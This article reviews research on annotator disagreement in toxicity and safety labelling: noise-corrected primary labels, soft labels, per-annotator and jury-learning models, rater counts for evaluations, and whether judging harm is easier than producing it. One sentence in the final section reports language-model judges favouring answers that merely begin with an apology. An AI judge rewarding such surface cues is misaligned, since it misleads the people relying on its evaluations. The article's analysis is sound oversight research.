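### Scoring a classifier against individuals

Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. Annotators sometimes contradict themselves, so counting every vote that differed from a decision would have overstated the disagreement. The researchers instead tried to estimate each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times.

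Their main test used Jigsaw's toxicity data, which included 100,696 repeated judgments. If someone departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers to the same comment will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* about 0.176. The researchers then removed this much noise from the votes. By their formula, an observed toxic share of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%.

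They drew ten primary labels for each comment from the corrected shares and compared the classifier's output with all ten. The table shows results for a neural network based on a popular entry in Jigsaw's public competition and an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label. Precision is the share of "toxic" decisions that are right, and recall is the share of "toxic" labels that the classifier predicts. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, counting ties as half.

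| Classifier and measure | Against majority labels | Against individuals' primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Real classifier, ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Real classifier, precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Real classifier, recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |
| Perfect majority predictor, ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 |
| Perfect majority predictor, precision | 1.0 | 0.774 |
| Perfect majority predictor, recall | 1.0 | 0.494 |

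The real classifier is several years old, but the second set of results depends on the annotators and not on the technology. A recall of 0.494 means that about half of all "toxic" views concerned comments that most people considered acceptable. No classifier could satisfy those people and the majority at the same time. (The paper's abstract describes a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, which compares the best published model with the imaginary one.)

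The 0.734 is only a rough ceiling, however. It applies to a classifier that answers only yes or no, and one that ranked comments by the share of people who found them toxic could have a higher ROC AUC. The figure also depends on how the researchers estimate the noise, and a method that did not use the repeated judgments gave 0.806. In a check on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, the correction moved measured accuracy only 27.4% of the way towards its value for those annotators' most common answers.

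Gordon and colleagues found much less disagreement in tasks with clearer answers. A classifier that always predicted the majority label matched 99.7% of primary labels for the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91.1% for the object in a picture. It matched 79.5% for adult content on web pages and 62.6% for the credibility of news articles.

### Training on all the votes

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to train on the distribution of votes, known as a soft label. If a share *s* of annotators said "unsafe", the penalty becomes −*s* log(*p*) − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability for "unsafe". The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *s*, so a 3–2 vote for "unsafe" pushes the classifier towards 60%. The share is still a rough estimate, with a standard error of 22 percentage points when five annotators are drawn from a population divided 60–40.

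Soft labels did not make the HateXplain model more accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues report 57.7% accuracy on disputed posts, almost the same as with majority labels. But when the model misclassified posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.648 with soft labels, compared with 0.710 with majority labels.

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not who they were. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of who disagreed by predicting each annotator's label separately. Their model has a shared part that processes the text and a small output layer for each annotator. Each annotator's labels train that person's layer, and everyone's labels train the shared part. To get a single decision, the model takes a majority vote of the predicted labels.

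On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled by about three of 18 annotators, this method matched the majority labels slightly better than a model trained on them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 59.49, compared with 57.32 for that model. The gain came from fewer false alarms, which raised precision from 49.53 to 59.03. Recall fell from 68.78 to 59.98, so a company worried mainly about missing hate speech might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

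The researchers suggest that majority votes make labels inconsistent. The same phrase may be labelled hateful in one post and acceptable in another because different people judged the two posts, whereas one person's labels are likely to be more consistent.

The results were less clear for emotions in Reddit posts. The per-annotator model beat the ordinary one on two of six emotions, and on four of six after the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, but the ranges of scores largely overlapped. Muhumuza and colleagues found that predicting each HateXplain annotator's labels separately lowered accuracy on disputed posts to 54.5%. They included anyone who had labelled at least 50 training posts, while the Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 each. They also averaged the model's predictions for all 106 annotators, which could have outweighed minority views that the model had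 learned.

Predicted annotator votes can show which decisions need a human check, even if predicting them doesn't make the model more accurate. For posts from Gab, Davani and colleagues multiplied the predicted "hate" share by the predicted "not hate" share, which gives 0 for unanimity and 0.25 for an even split. This product averaged 0.049 when the model was right and 0.170 when it was wrong.

### Choosing a jury

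When annotators disagree, someone has to decide whose views count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs a classifier make that choice openly. For example, a moderator might fill a 12-seat jury with six women and six men, or reserve four seats for Black jurors when a comment is about race.

The system then reaches a decision in four steps:

1. It predicts how every annotator in the dataset would score the comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
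2. It draws many random juries that fit the moderator's description.
3. It averages the predicted scores within each jury.
4. It takes the median of those averages, and calls the comment toxic if the result is above 1.

The makeup of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose six jurors would score a comment 1.6 and the other six 0.6. The average is 1.1, so the comment is classed as toxic. Replacing two of the stricter jurors with jurors who would score it 0.6 lowers the average to 0.93 and reverses the decision.

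Gordon and colleagues trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' comment dataset. An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding each annotator's demographic groups reduced this error to 0.81, and adding what the system learned from the annotator's past ratings reduced it to 0.61. This fits the earlier evidence that demographics only weakly predict how one person will label a text. The system also predicted the average score of ten annotators better than the ordinary classifier (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), partly because its input identified the ten people who had rated the comment.

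*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, claims that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. The ordinary classifier's errors support part of this claim. Its error was 0.87 for white annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, but it was no larger for Hispanic (0.87) or Asian (0.83) annotators than for white ones, and it was larger for men (0.94) than for women (0.86). With jury learning, the errors for all these groups were between 0.57 and 0.65.

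The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to each design a jury, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The choice of jury can therefore make a substantial difference, but these results don't show that the new decisions were better.

Personalised prediction goes further and predicts each user's own judgement. Li and colleagues report that personalisation improved predictions of people's harm ratings in PluriHarms. This approach suits a filter that each user sets for their own feed, but it cannot settle whether a platform should delete a post for everyone.

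### Predicting disagreement in 2025

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested these methods on new data, though not on harm. The 15 teams worked with datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The 2023 edition had covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. Teams could predict the distribution of votes, each annotator's own label, or both.

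Irony had by far the most texts, with 18,778 exchanges in nine languages and 506 annotators. The winning team's predicted vote shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that always gave the most frequent distribution. In predicting individual annotators' labels, the team was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always chose the most frequent label. No other team beat that second baseline by a statistically significant margin.

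The overall winner, Opt-ICL, showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. These examples greatly improved its predictions. Demographic information made almost no difference, though another team using a smaller model found nationality and ethnicity useful. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well any method would work for a new user.

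### How many raters does a test need?

Recent simulations suggest that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even several of the rare test sets with multiple separate ratings did not have enough per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for each dataset they tested on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

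Both studies treated the ratings of different items as independent. But a strict rater is strict on every item, so 1,000 ratings from 50 people contain less information than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling real raters along with their ratings. They simulated one model that answered like a fresh sample of raters and a worse one with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell them apart.

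| Dataset | What the test compares | Total ratings needed | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Most common labels | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES-350 | Distributions of votes | 1,000 | 100 |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments | Most common labels | 2,500 | 1 |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments | Distributions of votes | 1,000 | 20 |

Comparing models by their distributions of labels took fewer ratings in total, but more raters per item, than comparing them by their most common labels. This makes sense because a majority vote discards information that has already been collected. On DICES, with 20% of answers altered instead of 30%, 2,500 ratings were enough to separate the models by distributions, while even 50,000 were not enough to separate them by their most common labels.

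When the researchers ignored who had given which rating, the best number of raters for comparing distributions fell from 100 to 40 on DICES and from 20 to 9 on the comments. These figures are approximate because the study tried only a few budgets and panel sizes. Real models also make systematic rather than random mistakes. A safety test with 1,000 ratings and 100 raters per item would cover only ten conversations, far too few to find rare dangers.

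### Why a system still needs one answer

A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, even when people disagree about it. Gordon and colleagues (2021) point out that a model could therefore predict people's votes perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. If 60% of people find a post toxic, and wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving it up, removing it is the choice that the fewest people will dispute, though the other 40% may still disagree.

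The case for a single label is even stronger when a company enforces a written policy, because users need to know the rule and be able to appeal mistakes.

Even when a filter must make a single decision about an answer, the individual votes are worth keeping because the best decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose letting an unsafe answer through is three times as bad as blocking a safe one. Then the filter should block any answer with more than a 25% chance of being unsafe. If the vote share is a fair estimate of that chance, the filter should block an answer that 30% of raters call unsafe, although a majority vote would label it safe. A company that kept only the majority label could not apply that threshold or change it later.

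### Is judging harm easier than producing it?

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that evaluating an AI's output is generally easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku, for instance, takes much less work than solving one. If this also holds for judging harm, people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by evaluating what those systems produce.

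Agreement figures can't test this directly, because they don't measure how hard it is to write a safe answer. But if each item has one correct label, they do put an upper limit on raters' accuracy. When two raters disagree, at most one is right, so if they agree on a share *A* of items, their average accuracy is at most (1 + *A*) / 2. BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, so their accuracy was at most about 91%. For DICES raters, whose agreement was an estimated 57%, the limit is about 79%.

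High agreement does not prove that judges are right. If the BeaverTails crowdworkers had been wrong every time they agreed, their accuracy would have been 9%. That is very unlikely, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out. In a milder case of shared error, nine of 11 language-model judges favoured answers that merely began with an apology.

Low agreement is also poor evidence that judging is hard, because the question may not have a single correct answer. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the tweets were no easier to understand with full guidelines, but agreement rose greatly because the annotators were all answering the same question.

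Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules. Anyone who runs the checker on the same files gets the same result. Finding the proof may take years and checking it may take minutes, so Leike's claim clearly holds. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do that separately from checking the proof.

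Harm judgments have no equivalent of the formal statement unless someone writes a detailed rule, and even then a person has to interpret it. Some also depend on facts the judge may not know, such as whether bomb-making instructions would work. A chatbot can write plausible instructions in seconds, so in such cases judging an answer may well be harder than writing it.

One team in the 2025 competition tried best-of-N sampling, in which a system produces several answers and picks the best. The method helps in mathematics, but Leonardelli and colleagues report that it did not transfer well to predicting human labels, while averaging or voting over the answers reliably helped. Picking one answer may be less useful when people disagree about which is right. This is limited evidence about toxicity and safety labels, since none of the competition's four tasks involved harm.

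Leike's claim is more plausible for narrow questions about harm. Annotators of the *WildGuard* test set, for example, agreed more on whether a chatbot had refused than on whether its answer was harmful. It would probably also be easier to judge whether an answer gives a dose or names a supplier. To test the claim, researchers could ask the same people to write safe answers to difficult prompts and to judge other people's answers, then have specialists check the answers and judgments against a written standard.
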